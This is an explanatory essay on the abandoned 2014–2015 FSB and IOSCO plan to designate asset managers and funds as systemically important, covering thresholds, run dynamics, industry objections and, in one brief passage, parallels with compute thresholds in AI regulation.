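# The Abandoned Plan to Designate Asset Managers as Systemically Important, and Its Lessons for AI

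## What systemic designation is and who decides it

Systemic designation is an official decision that a financial firm is so important to the rest of the economy that it must carry extra duties. Governments began designating banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In 2014 and 2015 two international bodies, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), proposed methods for designating investment funds and the companies that manage them. The largest of those companies opposed the idea. The two bodies put it on hold in July 2015, and in 2017 the FSB issued recommendations on the industry's activities instead. Governments now face much the same choice with artificial intelligence, where they must decide whether to single out particular developers and models or write rules for particular uses.

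### Why governments began naming banks

In the crisis, the collapse of a few large institutions spread quickly through the financial system. According to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), governments spent considerable public money propping up institutions that were insolvent or close to it, because they feared a meltdown of markets. The rescues also created a problem, because lenders who expect the state to save a large bank have little reason to charge it more when it takes bigger risks. The bank can then borrow cheaply to take those risks, while the public bears the losses if they go wrong. Economists call this moral hazard, and the banks that benefit from it are commonly called "too big to fail."

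The G20, a forum of the largest economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to coordinate the response to the financial crisis. *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions*, the FSB's October 2010 plan for the biggest firms, defines an institution as systemically important if it is so large, complex and entangled with others that its disorderly failure would seriously disrupt finance and the wider economy. The definition depends on how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is, so even a very cautious bank can qualify.

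A bank on the list must hold more capital, meaning shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders and depositors lose anything. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) groups the banks into buckets, and those in higher buckets must hold more capital. Each bank must also have a minimum amount of debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares if it fails, so that investors rather than taxpayers pay for the rescue. Regulators from the countries where it operates plan for its resolution, which means recapitalising it or winding it up while keeping its essential services running. Supervisors also expect more of its risk management, data and internal controls than they do of other banks.

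The FSB published its first list, with 29 names, in November 2011, in an announcement reproduced by the financial markets news site Mondo Visione. The newest list, dated 25 November 2026, also has 29. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), JP Morgan Chase is alone in the fourth bucket, five banks are in the third, seven are in the second, 16 are in the first, and the fifth is empty.

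The policy has a fairly good record, although much of the evidence comes from the FSB itself. The FSB's 2021 evaluation found that the reforms had made large banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with a net benefit to society. Credit Suisse, a designated bank, still failed two years later, and the FSB said temporary public funding had helped limit the damage.

### From banks to other firms

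The 2010 framework started with banks but already included a plan to look at insurers, market infrastructure such as clearing houses, and other non-banks. G20 leaders endorsed it at their Seoul summit that November. A year later, at Cannes, they asked the FSB to work with IOSCO on methods for identifying systemically important firms that were neither banks nor insurers. They repeated the request at St Petersburg in September 2013 and asked for proposals for public consultation by the end of the year. On 8 January 2014 the FSB published its first proposal, *Assessment Methodologies for Identifying Non-Bank Non-Insurer Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014). Regulators shorten the category's official name to NBNI G-SIFI.

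The reasoning was that if size and financial ties to other firms make a bank's failure dangerous, they might do the same for a fund's, and that tighter rules on banks alone give risky business a reason to move elsewhere. According to the FSB, the non-bank sector grew twice as fast as banking in 2024, reaching $256.8 trillion.

Even so, designation has had limited success beyond banks. The FSB published a first list of systemic insurers in 2013, suspended the exercise from 2020 and ended it in 2022, in favour of monitoring the whole sector. It still keeps a list, begun in 2017, of clearing houses that are systemically important in more than one country. No fund or firm was ever designated under the method for funds, asset managers and other non-banks, and by October 2025 the FSB had not resumed work on it.

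### Who sits on the FSB and IOSCO

The FSB is a small organisation with very senior members. Its secretariat in Basel has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities. Its decision-making body, the Plenary, has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions, plus officials from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), these representatives are central bank governors, heads of the main regulators, their immediate deputies, or deputy finance ministers. The United States sends officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, chairs the FSB. Mark Carney, then Governor, was chair when the FSB proposed its plan for funds.

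Central banks and finance ministries dominate the FSB's membership. The *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2025) lists only five national members that are dedicated securities regulators, including the SEC.

IOSCO is the international association of securities regulators. Its members oversee stock and bond markets, brokers and funds, and together they regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, according to the FSB (2015). It dates from 1983 and has its secretariat in Madrid. According to IOSCO's *Annual Report 2019*, each ordinary member, normally a national securities commission, has one vote, and a board that then had 34 members runs the organisation from day to day. Exchanges and industry associations can join as affiliates, which have no vote but are encouraged to contribute to IOSCO's policy work. IOSCO's 2014 membership list has 124 ordinary members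 and 64 affiliates. The affiliates include ICI Global and the European Fund and Asset Management Association, two trade bodies of the fund industry, which the plan would have covered.

Neither the FSB nor IOSCO can bind a country. The FSB's articles state that its policy decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and members can recuse themselves from work that does not fit their own law. IOSCO relies on cooperation among regulators, whose powers come from national legislation. A designated bank holds extra capital because its national regulator requires it to. Governments can therefore delay adopting agreed standards. In October 2025 the FSB reported that Britain and the United States had still not implemented the last of the bank capital standards that regulators had agreed in 2017, and that the United States had announced no new timetable.

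The FSB also decides by consensus, which under its articles means that a decision passes if no member objects. A single member can therefore block a proposal, and can also decline to apply one after it is adopted. Some countries have their own designation powers that do have legal force. In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can place a non-bank firm under Federal Reserve supervision.

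### Managers, funds and the race to redeem

An asset manager invests money for clients, who own the assets and bear the gains and losses. The usual measure of its size is assets under management (AUM), the total value of what it invests for them. A firm can have trillions of dollars in AUM but a much smaller balance sheet of its own.

Much of that money is in funds. A fund pools the money of many investors in one portfolio and is typically a separate legal entity from its manager. If the manager goes bankrupt, its general creditors have no claim on the fund's assets. In the United States and the European Union, an outside custodian must hold those assets. In a separately managed account, a single client, often a pension fund or an insurer, owns the portfolio and hires the manager to run it. In 2014 the FSB left open how to treat these accounts, noting that they made up a large part of the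 industry and that authorities needed to do more work on their risks.

A fund owes its investors only their share of the portfolio's current value, while a bank owes its depositors a fixed sum even if its loans lose value. Falling prices alone therefore cannot bankrupt a fund that has not borrowed, a feature the FSB described as a "shock absorber". It works less well when a fund uses leverage or promises investors cash sooner than it can sell its assets.

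Leverage means investing with borrowed money or derivatives, so that a fund's exposure exceeds its investors' capital. Suppose a fund takes $100 million from investors, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of bonds. If the bonds fall by 10%, the investors lose 40% of their money. If the bonds fall by more than 25%, the investors have nothing left and the lenders start to lose money too. Lenders who expect this may call in their loans or demand more collateral, and the fund then has to sell bonds while prices are falling.

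Redemption is the investor's right to return shares to the fund for cash, which many open-ended funds offer every day. An investor leaving a closed-end fund usually has to sell the shares to someone else. A fund has a liquidity mismatch when it promises to repay investors faster than it can sell its assets without moving their price.

A small example shows why this can set off a race to withdraw. Ten investors each own a tenth of a $100 million fund, which holds $20 million in cash and $80 million in bonds that rarely trade. The fund repays anyone who asks at the latest quoted value, so each stake is worth $10 million. Two investors leave and take all the cash. Three more then ask for their money, so the fund must raise $30 million by selling bonds. Buyers in a rushed sale will pay only 80 cents on the dollar, so the fund must sell bonds it had valued at $37.5 million. Its remaining bonds,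 previously valued at $42.5 million, are worth $34 million at the new price. The five investors who stayed now have $6.8 million each, while the five who left got $10 million each.

The bonds were sound, and the loss came from selling them quickly. It fell entirely on the investors who waited, so anyone who expects others to withdraw has a good reason to withdraw first. Other funds with the same bonds must now mark them down too, which may start a similar rush to withdraw. Managers have defences such as swing pricing, which adjusts the fund's share price so that departing investors bear the cost of the sales they cause, and gates, which limit how much investors can withdraw at one time.

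### Firms or practices, numbers or judgement

A regulator worried about that fund could use either of two kinds of rule. An entity-based rule applies to a particular firm because of what it is or how large it is. The regulator names the fund, or its manager, and gives it duties that its rivals do not have. An activity-based rule applies to a practice, whoever carries it out. For instance, every fund that holds hard-to-sell bonds might have to stop offering cash on demand.

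The G20's reforms after the crisis included both entity-based and activity-based rules. The list of systemically important banks is entity-based, while the commitment to put standardised derivatives through clearing houses applies to the trade, whether or not the parties are on a list. The FSB acknowledged in a footnote to its 2014 proposal that systemic risk can also arise in markets, products and instruments. It focused on the failure of institutions, a choice the industry would later attack, because that was what the G20 had asked for.

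An entity-based rule can cover everything a firm does, including practices regulators have not yet thought of, but it misses the same conduct at competing firms and gives the named firm a strong motive to fight it. An activity-based rule treats competitors alike, but it depends on the regulator knowing in advance which practice is dangerous, and it can overlook the risk that builds up when a single firm does many permitted things at once. The two approaches can overlap, since a rule on a practice may exempt small firms.

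Regulators draw up the bank list largely from numeric scores. The Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, publishes 13 high-level indicators for the banks it assesses, along with the cut-offs between buckets. The FSB thought this approach would not work for non-banks because data were patchy, often confidential and hard to compare across countries. It proposed to rely more on supervisory judgement, which is the regulator's discretion to add, exclude or designate a firm on grounds other than a numeric score.

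The plan used a materiality threshold, set at $100 billion for most funds, only to select funds for detailed examination. National authorities could also add funds below the threshold. Officials would then have decided, case by case, which funds belonged on the final list.

With a threshold, a firm knows whether it is covered and has little to argue about. But it is easy to stay just below a threshold, so the FSB considered also collecting names from a band beneath it. Officials who use judgement can catch small but dangerous cases that a threshold would miss, but they have to give reasons, and a firm with good lawyers and economists can dispute those reasons for a long time.

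AI policy has its own versions of these terms. An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models. An AI model is the trained system, which the developer or its customers build into products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for what the model can do, much as the FSB used AUM for a fund's importance. Some laws now single out AI models by a threshold or by official decision. The European Union's AI Act sets a training compute threshold and also lets the European Commission designate models that fall below it.

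## The 2014 and 2015 proposals for identifying systemic funds and managers

The FSB and IOSCO published their method in January 2014 and a heavily revised version in March 2015. Both versions also covered securities brokers and finance companies, which make loans but usually take no deposits. By 2015 the rules for those firms were nearly final, but the rules for funds, which IOSCO had drafted, were still changing. The second version added a test for asset managers.

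### How trouble at one fund could spread

According to the FSB, trouble at a non-bank is most likely to reach other firms through three channels. The non-bank may fail to pay the banks and brokers it owes. It may sell assets so quickly that prices fall for everyone else who holds them. Or it may stop providing a service that its customers cannot easily get elsewhere.

The standard example of unpaid debts is Long-Term Capital Management, a highly leveraged American hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. In 2015 the FSB cited a US government audit of the case, which found that the fund had built positions large enough to threaten the financial system, mainly because the banks and brokers dealing with it had not enforced their own risk standards. This is a good reason to watch leveraged funds, and at least as good a reason to supervise the banks that lend to them.

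As an example of forced selling, the FSB cited the "quant crisis" of August 2007. Several hedge funds that traded on mathematical models owned much the same shares. Some lost money on credit investments and sold shares to raise cash. Prices moved against the others, which then had to sell as well, and by the first week of August the selling had reached stock markets outside the United States. Because the trouble came from many funds having similar positions, a regulator who examined one fund at a time could easily have missed it.

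In 2015 the FSB cited studies in which concentrated selling by funds pushed down prices in thinly traded markets, such as risky corporate bonds and emerging market debt. But it acknowledged that researchers had mostly studied funds as a group, and it asked respondents when a single fund's sales might do harm distinct from that of industry-wide selling. This was a serious gap in the case for designation, since a list of dangerous funds is only useful if some of the danger comes from particular funds.

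In 2014 the FSB thought the loss of a critical service was hardly a concern with funds, because investors can choose among so many similar ones. In 2015 it restored this as a channel of systemic risk, arguing that a fund might be an important source of trading in, for example, certain derivatives, but it did not identify any such fund.

### Five factors and very little data

To judge how much damage a failure would do, the FSB proposed five "impact factors", which were close to those regulators already used for banks:

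- size
- interconnectedness, meaning a firm's financial ties to other firms, including what it owes them
- substitutability, or how easily others could take over what it does
- complexity, which makes a failing firm slower and more expensive to wind up
- global activities, because a failure spreads further if the firm has assets and debts in many countries.

Each factor had a set of indicators, for a total of 16 for funds in 2014 and 22 in 2015. One indicator directly measured liquidity mismatch by comparing how fast a fund could sell its assets with how fast its investors could withdraw their money. In the 2014 version, a higher score meant more risk, and a fund that needed 20 days to sell its portfolio but repaid investors in two days would score 10.

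As with banks, the assessment was supposed to consider only the damage a fund's or manager's failure would cause, not how likely it was to fail. The FSB did not fully follow this in 2015, when it added an indicator for how much collateral a fund had posted relative to its net assets and explained that this was relevant to both the probability of distress and its impact.

The larger difficulty was getting data. In early 2013 the FSB had asked its members for data on their three largest finance companies, partly to test whether its indicators would work. Some countries sent detailed figures and others sent very little. Some did not regulate finance companies, some did not collect the relevant data, and some could not share what they had.

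Funds were not much easier to assess. Securities regulators had traditionally concentrated on how firms treat investors, so many had never collected the data needed to study financial stability. A fund's net assets were usually public, but its total exposure and how quickly it could sell its holdings often were not. The FSB noted that even regulators with this information often could not legally share it with regulators abroad, except in enforcement cases.

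Without comparable numbers, the FSB could not score funds as regulators score banks. It decided that national regulators should treat the indicators as guidance and explain their conclusions in writing. Given the data, it seems to have had little alternative. But without a formula, two regulators could reach opposite conclusions about similar funds.

### January 2014: a single line for funds

In the first version, regulators would examine any fund with at least $100 billion in net assets. Net assets are what is left for investors after subtracting the fund's debts, so they don't show how much the fund has borrowed. The FSB therefore added an alternative threshold for hedge funds, which often use a lot of leverage. Regulators would also examine a hedge fund if its gross notional exposure reached a figure still to be chosen between $400 billion and $600 billion.

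Gross notional exposure is the sum of all a fund's positions, including its bets that prices will fall. Derivatives count at the value of the assets they refer to. If a fund with $10 billion of investors' money owns $30 billion of bonds and has bet against $20 billion of other bonds, its gross notional exposure is $50 billion.

This measure is simple and hard to manipulate, but it counts a hedge as extra exposure. Suppose a fund buys $10 billion of bonds and protects itself by betting against $10 billion of nearly identical ones. Its measured exposure is $20 billion, although it may have very little to lose. Some respondents wanted to let funds subtract such positions. The FSB was reluctant because hedges can stop working in a crisis and regulators lacked the detailed data to check them. It still asked for further views.

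A harder question was what to designate. The FSB considered four possibilities:

- a single fund
- a "family" of funds that one manager runs on the same or similar strategies
- a manager on its own
- a manager together with all its funds.

The 2014 proposal assessed funds individually, mainly because a fund owns its assets and its portfolio creates the exposure to other firms. Another reason was that regulators in the United States and the European Union were beginning to collect data on individual funds.

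Each of the alternatives had an argument in its favor. If one manager ran ten similar funds of $50 billion each, they might all sell the same assets at once, yet none would reach the $100 billion threshold. A manager can also create risks of its own, for example by lending out securities. And since the manager decides how its funds invest, a scandal there could lead investors to pull out of all of them. The FSB asked for comments on all four possibilities. It also asked whether it should assess activities rather than firms, and explained that it had started with firms partly to stay consistent with its methods for banks and insurers.

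Some of the evidence in the 2014 proposal counted against it. According to industry data that the FSB cited, an average of 291 US mutual funds liquidated every year between 2000 and 2012, and another 296 merged. Even together, the liquidations had no systemic effect on markets. About 578 hedge funds also closed each year between 2000 and 2011. Most of these funds were presumably far smaller than $100 billion, so the figures are weak evidence about how the largest funds would fail. But they do show that closing a fund is usually an ordinary event, which is rarely true of closing a large bank.

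### March 2015: separate tests for funds and managers

More than 50 firms, trade bodies and individuals replied to the first version, and most wrote about funds. They generally agreed with assessing funds rather than managers, although they thought managers' activities also deserved attention, and many wanted more emphasis on leverage. The FSB then gave leverage more emphasis, but it also added a test for managers. The two tests would be separate, so regulators could designate a fund without its manager, or a manager without any of its funds.

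For private funds, which include hedge funds and private equity, the FSB proposed a single threshold in 2015 of $400 billion in gross notional exposure. It asked whether another figure, such as $200 billion, would be better. It also dropped the $100 billion net asset threshold for these funds. A private equity fund with $120 billion in net assets and no leverage would therefore have met the 2014 threshold but not the 2015 one.

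The FSB proposed two main options for what it called traditional funds, such as mutual funds and exchange-traded funds. Under one, which focused on leverage, a fund would qualify if it had at least $30 billion in net assets and balance sheet leverage of three times that amount. As a backstop, a fund with $100 billion in net assets would qualify whether or not it had borrowed.

The leverage part of this option would have made little difference in the United States. American law generally limits a mutual fund's bank debt to a third of its total assets, so those assets can be at most 1.5 times its net assets, below the option's threshold of three times. In practice, only the backstop would have applied to these funds, and it was the same $100 billion threshold as in 2014. Balance sheet leverage also leaves out derivatives, so a fund could use them to take on a great deal of exposure without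 coming closer to the leverage threshold.

The other option used gross assets, which include whatever a fund has bought with borrowed money. Funds with $200 billion or more would qualify unless they could show that they were not dominant in their markets. The FSB suggested that a fund might be exempt if its trading was less than 0.5% of the daily trading in the assets it held, or if its net assets were less than 5% of what the market could trade in a day under stress.

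Read literally, the 5% test is almost impossible to pass, because a fund with $200 billion and no debt would need a market that trades $4 trillion a day in a crisis. The 0.5% test is far easier, especially for an index fund, which holds the securities in an index and trades relatively little. The FSB expected this option might exclude the major stock index funds because they are small compared with the markets they invest in. But the 0.5% test depends on how much a fund normally trades, and the worry was about how much it might have to sell in a panic.

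The FSB had also considered a simpler version, with the same $200 billion line and no exemptions, and asked for views on that too.

The test for managers was new, and the FSB was less sure of its ground. A manager usually owes little itself, so its own bankruptcy need not force its funds to sell anything. Respondents had pointed out that clients often switch managers while the assets stay with the same custodian. The FSB looked for situations in which this would not be so simple:

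- Some managers arrange to lend their clients' securities and promise to cover the loss if the borrower does not return them. A manager that had made many such promises could cause losses by failing to honour them.
- A lawsuit, a breakdown in its systems or the departure of key staff might lead investors to withdraw from many of its funds at the same time.
- Other firms might depend on a manager for prices or risk management systems and have no ready replacement.

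The FSB presented these as possibilities and asked for evidence on each.

The FSB suggested two size thresholds for managers, which it might use separately or together. The first was $100 billion in total assets on the manager's own balance sheet. A balance sheet that large would be unusual and would suggest that the firm does a lot besides managing money. The second was $1 trillion in assets under management (AUM), which is easier to find out and is relevant if the concern is that many clients will leave. The FSB acknowledged that AUM was a poor guide to some other risks, because the money belongs to the clients. AUM also includes separately managed accounts, which the FSB considered generally unlikely to cause widespread forced sales.

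Although the manager test was about activities, it was still an entity-based rule, because it covered what an individual manager did and not practices common to the whole industry. The FSB accepted that industry-wide regulation could also address risks from asset management, and wrote that it was concentrating on the risks "best addressed through a designation-based approach." It gave little explanation of how to identify those risks.

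In the second version, the FSB also proposed to leave out some very large investors. It was considering an exemption for sovereign wealth funds and public financial institutions because governments own and guarantee them. It was also inclined to exempt pension funds because they invest for the long term and many use outside managers whom the plan would already cover.

### Four invented cases

The four invented examples below show how much the choice of test mattered. In the table, "over the line" means that the fund or manager would go forward for detailed assessment.

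| Case | January 2014 | March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock index fund with $400 billion in net assets and no debt | Over the line | Over on the leverage option, because of the backstop; probably exempt on the gross assets option |
| Traditional fund with $40 billion in net assets and $120 billion of debt | Under the line | Over on the leverage option; under on the gross assets option |
| Hedge fund with $15 billion in net assets and $450 billion in gross notional exposure | Over or under, depending on the final figure | Over the line |
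| Manager with $2 trillion in AUM, a $20 billion balance sheet and no fund above $80 billion | No test for managers | Under on balance sheet; over on AUM |

The index fund exceeds every threshold based on size alone, but it could qualify for the exemption for funds that do not dominate their markets. If the shares it owns trade $300 billion a day and the fund accounts for $600 million of that, its share is 0.2%, below the 0.5% limit. It fails the 5% test because its net assets are larger than a whole day's trading, but the FSB wrote "or" between the two tests, so passing one should be enough.

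The leveraged fund has $160 billion in gross assets, four times what its investors put in, so a 25% fall in the assets' value would wipe out their investment. Most people would probably consider it more dangerous than the index fund. It would have been below the 2014 threshold, and would have exceeded the 2015 threshold only under the leverage option. A US mutual fund could not borrow this much, so the fund in this example would have to be based in a country with looser rules.

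Under the gross assets option, then, regulators would by default have examined neither of these two funds. The funds most likely to still be examined were very large ones in markets with little trading. For example, a $250 billion corporate bond fund that accounted for $400 million of the $40 billion traded daily in those bonds would have a 1% share, so it would get no exemption. This fits the fear of forced selling fairly well, because such a fund would struggle to find buyers quickly.

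The hedge fund shows why net assets alone are not enough. Its $15 billion in net assets is far below the $100 billion threshold, but its exposure is 30 times that, or $450 billion. Under the 2014 proposal, the outcome would have depended on an exposure threshold the FSB had not chosen. The fund would have been above a threshold of $400 billion but below one of $500 billion.

None of the manager's funds is large enough to qualify unless the fund has borrowed heavily. The manager itself invests $2 trillion, which is twice the AUM threshold, but it could have avoided detailed assessment entirely if the FSB had adopted only the balance sheet threshold. The FSB did not specify what using the two thresholds "in combination" would mean. This manager would have been included if meeting either one was enough, but left out if it had to meet both.

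National regulators could correct some of these results by adding a fund or manager below the threshold, but they would then have had to defend the addition as their own judgment.

### Which real managers and funds were over the lines

The largest managers were far above $1 trillion. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Allianz each managed more than $2 trillion at the end of 2014, according to *Largest asset managers hold 78 trillion, top 30 players* (2015). IR Magazine's *US increases share assets among worlds top managers* reported that BlackRock led the previous year's ranking with $4.3 trillion, well ahead of Vanguard in second place with $2.8 trillion.

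Federal Financial Analytics' *Systemic Designation for Non-Bank/Non-Insurance Companies* (2015), a briefing from a Washington consultancy, said that only US managers would meet the thresholds. That was wrong for the AUM threshold, which the German firm Allianz met, but it may have been close to right about which firms would have faced a full assessment. The FSB did not want to assess a manager separately if it belonged to a bank or insurer that regulators had already assessed and supervised as a whole group. State Street was already on the list of systemic banks and Allianz on the list of systemic insurers, so the managers they owned would probably have dropped out, leaving BlackRock and Vanguard from the top four. The exemption did not extend to funds, so regulators could still have assessed any large fund that State Street or Allianz managed.

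The amount of money in funds at stake is harder to state precisely. *Designation's Vast Reach into Investor Portfolios* (Stevens, 2015) estimated that more than $9.7 trillion of the $18.1 trillion in US regulated funds could have come under Federal Reserve supervision. The estimate combined the $1 trillion threshold for managers with the $100 billion threshold for funds. Stevens was president of the Investment Company Institute, which represents American funds.

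That is about 54% of the market, but it is best read as an upper limit because it assumes that regulators would designate every fund and manager they assessed. It also overstates the fund total. If a manager had one fund above $100 billion, Stevens included all its other US regulated funds, even though the FSB's test would have applied only to the large fund.

The threshold for hedge funds matched the risk best but was the hardest to apply, because it relied on gross notional exposure. The FSB noted that this figure was not public and that regulators in some countries did not collect it either, so outsiders could not make even a rough list of the funds above the threshold. New rules in the United States and the European Union were improving reporting, but discrepancies between the figures remained.

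### From a confidential list to a published one

An international oversight group, with co-chairs nominated by the FSB and IOSCO, would first compile "Stage 0" lists of the firms and funds above each threshold. It would work mainly from public information and share the names only among its members. It would then assign each fund or manager to the country where it had its headquarters.

The regulator in that country would next draw up its own "Stage 1" list, the first step that involved judgement. It could add firms below the threshold, and it would remove subsidiaries of banks and insurers that regulators had already assessed. The 2015 version required it to give the oversight group its reasons for leaving out any firm. The regulator also had to decide which method to apply to each firm, which could matter for a firm with several kinds of business.

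The regulator would then gather data on all the indicators, interviewing the firm if necessary, and write what the FSB called a "Narrative Assessment", where it would exercise most of its judgement. The assessment had to discuss every indicator and explain how a failure would spread. The invented index fund would stand out for its size, and perhaps for the number of countries where investors could buy it, but it has no debt and its shares are fairly easy to sell. The hedge fund would look unimportant by net assets but alarming by leverage, and its banks might lose a great deal if it failed. The method did not weight these facts or set a score above which a fund was systemic. Regulators could also consider anything else they thought relevant.

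There were only nine indicators for managers, and several called for a written opinion more than a number. One was how difficult the firm would be to wind up, including how easily its contracts could be transferred to another manager. Another was whether its corporate structure could let trouble spread to or from its other businesses.

The hedge fund trade association, MFA, complained that the FSB had produced a long list of indicators without thresholds and had not explained how the indicators would distinguish a systemic risk from an ordinary one, according to *MFA Submits Comments to FSB and IOSCO Regarding Methodology for Designating G-SIFIs*. That description was fair, but the lack of thresholds may not have been a fault, because the FSB had little data for calculating sensible ones.

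The national regulator would send the completed assessment to the oversight group with a recommendation. The group would check that countries were applying the method in the same way. It could ask for more analysis and seek comments from other countries where the firm had significant operations. It would send its views to the national regulator, which would make a preliminary decision and explain itself if it decided against designation. An FSB committee would then review the results, as would the IOSCO board for funds, managers and brokers. The committee could also compare the candidates with the banks and insurers already on the FSB's lists.

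The FSB and the national authorities would together settle the final list and repeat the exercise every year. The list would be alphabetical, with no buckets ranking the funds by importance. In 2014 the FSB planned to publish only the names, but in 2015 it promised to add a summary of the reasons for including each one.

The home regulator had a lot of influence over the process. It wrote the assessment, controlled much of the confidential data and made the recommendation. It often also sat on the FSB, which decides by consensus, so it could probably have kept one of its own firms off the list. Since the largest managers were American, the plan depended heavily on whether US officials wanted it to succeed.

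National regulators could consult the firms, but neither version of the procedure gave a fund or manager the right to read its assessment or reply to it before the FSB published the list.

### Duties to be decided later

The FSB did not explain in either version what a designated fund or manager would have to do. It planned to finish the methods by the end of 2015, then work out the extra duties, and then begin the assessments. It did not name any candidates, and its only guidance on the duties was a general principle that they should target the particular risks these firms posed.

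This order made some sense, because it is difficult to write rules for a group before deciding who is in it. But it meant asking firms to comment on a label without telling them its consequences. Many assumed these would be roughly the same as for banks. Stevens warned that American funds and managers would face bank-level capital requirements, Federal Reserve supervision and possible charges to help pay for the failure of systemic banks. The FSB's list could not impose these measures, which would have required a separate designation under US law. Federal Financial Analytics also expected significant capital and liquidity rules in countries that followed the plan, although it doubted that regulators in many countries had the legal power to impose them.

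A firm in this position had little to gain by waiting to learn its duties. BlackRock, Fidelity, Vanguard and the bond manager PIMCO were among those that lobbied regulators and lawmakers to reconsider, according to Treasury & Risk's *Asset Managers Face Tougher Oversight* (2016).

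## The asset managers' arguments against designation, tested

Public comment on the second version of the plan closed on 29 May 2015. The FSB (2015) published 47 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies, including Vanguard, Fidelity and PIMCO. Most of the industry's arguments appear in BlackRock's *Comments on the Consultative Document (2nd)* (2015). Stevens's trade body, the Investment Company Institute (ICI), made several of the same points more bluntly in *FSB Has No Basis in Data, Analysis for Targeting U.S. Funds* (2015).

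The managers had already fought designation in the United States. In September 2013 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research (OFR) published *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013), a study that FSOC had requested while it decided whether to consider managers for designation. The study described four weaknesses: herding into risky assets, sudden redemptions, leverage, and trouble at the management firms themselves. More than two dozen firms, lawyers and others wrote in to discredit it, according to American Banker's *Fidelity, BlackRock, PIMCO Criticize OFR Report, 'SIFI' Label*. Fidelity's general counsel called it "incomplete, inaccurate and misleading", and PIMCO's chief operating officer wanted FSOC to revise and reissue it. Peirce and Greene (2013), two researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, complained in *Office of Financial Research Study Titled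 "Asset Management and Financial Stability"* that the OFR had not asked for public comments, which left the SEC to do it.

Some of this criticism was fair. The OFR mostly described what could happen, and it admitted that it had little data on separate accounts, which made up about two-fifths or more of the money that US firms managed. But it did not recommend designating anyone, and it suggested analysing the industry activity by activity, which the managers themselves soon asked for.

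### Managers act as agents

BlackRock compared an asset manager to any business that provides a service for a fee. The client, not the manager, owns the assets and is the party to each trade. In an earlier letter about the OFR study, BlackRock's vice chairman, Barbara Novick, wrote that asset managers "do not 'fail'" in the sense that matters for a bailout, because they have no balance sheet activities to support.

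Haldane (2014), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, agreed with much of this in a speech, *The age of asset management?* He noted that BlackRock managed over $4 trillion but owned only $9 billion of assets itself. A fall in markets that would bankrupt a bank would leave such a firm solvent. Fraud or scandal could still ruin it, but these usually hit one firm at a time.

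Haldane still thought the industry took too much comfort from this. He considered the "fail" in "too big to fail" a distraction for asset managers, but he thought size mattered because a large manager's troubles could set off forced selling and a run on its funds. He conceded that failing funds had rarely done much damage, and only in small parts of the financial system. But the industry was growing quickly and buying assets that were harder to sell, so he did not think its history was much of a guide.

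The OFR also found that managers do not always behave like agents. In November 2007 the largest investor in Bank of America's Strategic Cash Portfolio, a $40 billion fund that resembled a money market fund, withdrew $20 billion after losses on mortgage securities. The bank supported the remaining investors and closed the fund. Managers have no legal duty to provide such support, but investors may come to count on it, and then rush to withdraw if they begin to doubt that the manager can pay. Some managers could not have paid much. At the end of 2012 Federated Investors, which had a book value of about $500 million, ran $285 billion of money market funds.

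The FSB had also worried about managers' promises to cover losses on securities that their clients lend. BlackRock replied that the manager would owe only the difference between the value of the securities and the collateral, which the parties recalculate every day. It added that many banks and custodians make the same promise, so designating managers would miss much of the business. This is a good answer, because the promise is equally risky whoever makes it, and a rule about the promise would cover every firm that makes it.

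The agency argument therefore shows that asset managers do not fit the main reason for designating banks, which is that their failure inflicts losses on creditors and depositors. It is a much weaker answer to Haldane's worry about forced selling, because funds can sell in a hurry even when their manager is solvent.

### Most public funds borrow little

BlackRock argued that the vast majority of funds should be outside the plan because they have little or no leverage. It accepted that highly leveraged funds might be an exception but did not think designation was the best way to deal with them.

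American law limits how much a mutual fund can borrow from banks, but funds can also get leverage from derivatives. The OFR cited research on credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller compensates the buyer if a borrower defaults. In 2004, 20% of the 100 largest US corporate bond funds sold them. By 2008, 60% did, and the average position had grown from 2% of a fund's net assets to almost 14%.

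In 2008, two bond funds that OppenheimerFunds sold to ordinary savers lost about 80% and 36% of their value, mainly because of derivatives tied to commercial mortgages. One of the funds could not make the payments it owed on those contracts, and OppenheimerFunds had to put in $150 million. The SEC later fined the company $35 million for not properly disclosing the risks.

These losses were terrible for the investors but did not threaten the financial system. They support BlackRock's point that smaller funds can also have dangerous leverage. BlackRock wanted regulators to look for leverage first and then examine other factors, which is more a reason to improve the test than to drop it.

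A fund with no debt can still do harm if its investors all want their money at once. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied this risk in a chapter of its April 2015 stability report. The chapter, *The Asset Management Industry and Financial Stability* (Oura, Arregui et al., 2015), concentrated on ordinary mutual funds and exchange-traded funds because regulators already recognised the risks of hedge funds and money market funds.

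The IMF economists first asked whether withdrawals from funds push down prices. Their VoxEU summary, *Asset management and financial stability*, reported that unexpected withdrawals seemed to reduce returns in emerging markets and, to a lesser extent, in the markets for risky US corporate bonds and municipal bonds. The economists found little effect on US shares or broad US bond funds, according to Brandao, in *Asset Management and Financial Stability*. They cautioned that cause and effect were hard to separate, since investors also leave funds because prices are falling.

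They also sorted bonds by the share that each bond's five largest mutual fund holders owned. In the 2008 crisis, credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand over a government bond, rose more for bonds with more concentrated ownership. For shares, the OFR cited a 2012 paper by Hau and Lai, who attributed 10.5% of the 52% fall in the US stock market during the crisis to distressed selling by mutual funds.

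There was some reason to expect worse in future. The IMF (2014) had warned the previous October that money flowing into mutual funds was making credit markets look easier to trade in than they were. It estimated how long funds would need to sell their bonds by comparing their holdings with dealers' bond inventories. US mutual funds generally have to pay departing investors within seven days.

Low leverage makes a fund unlikely to go bankrupt, but mass withdrawals can still do harm. How much harm they do depends mostly on what the fund owns.

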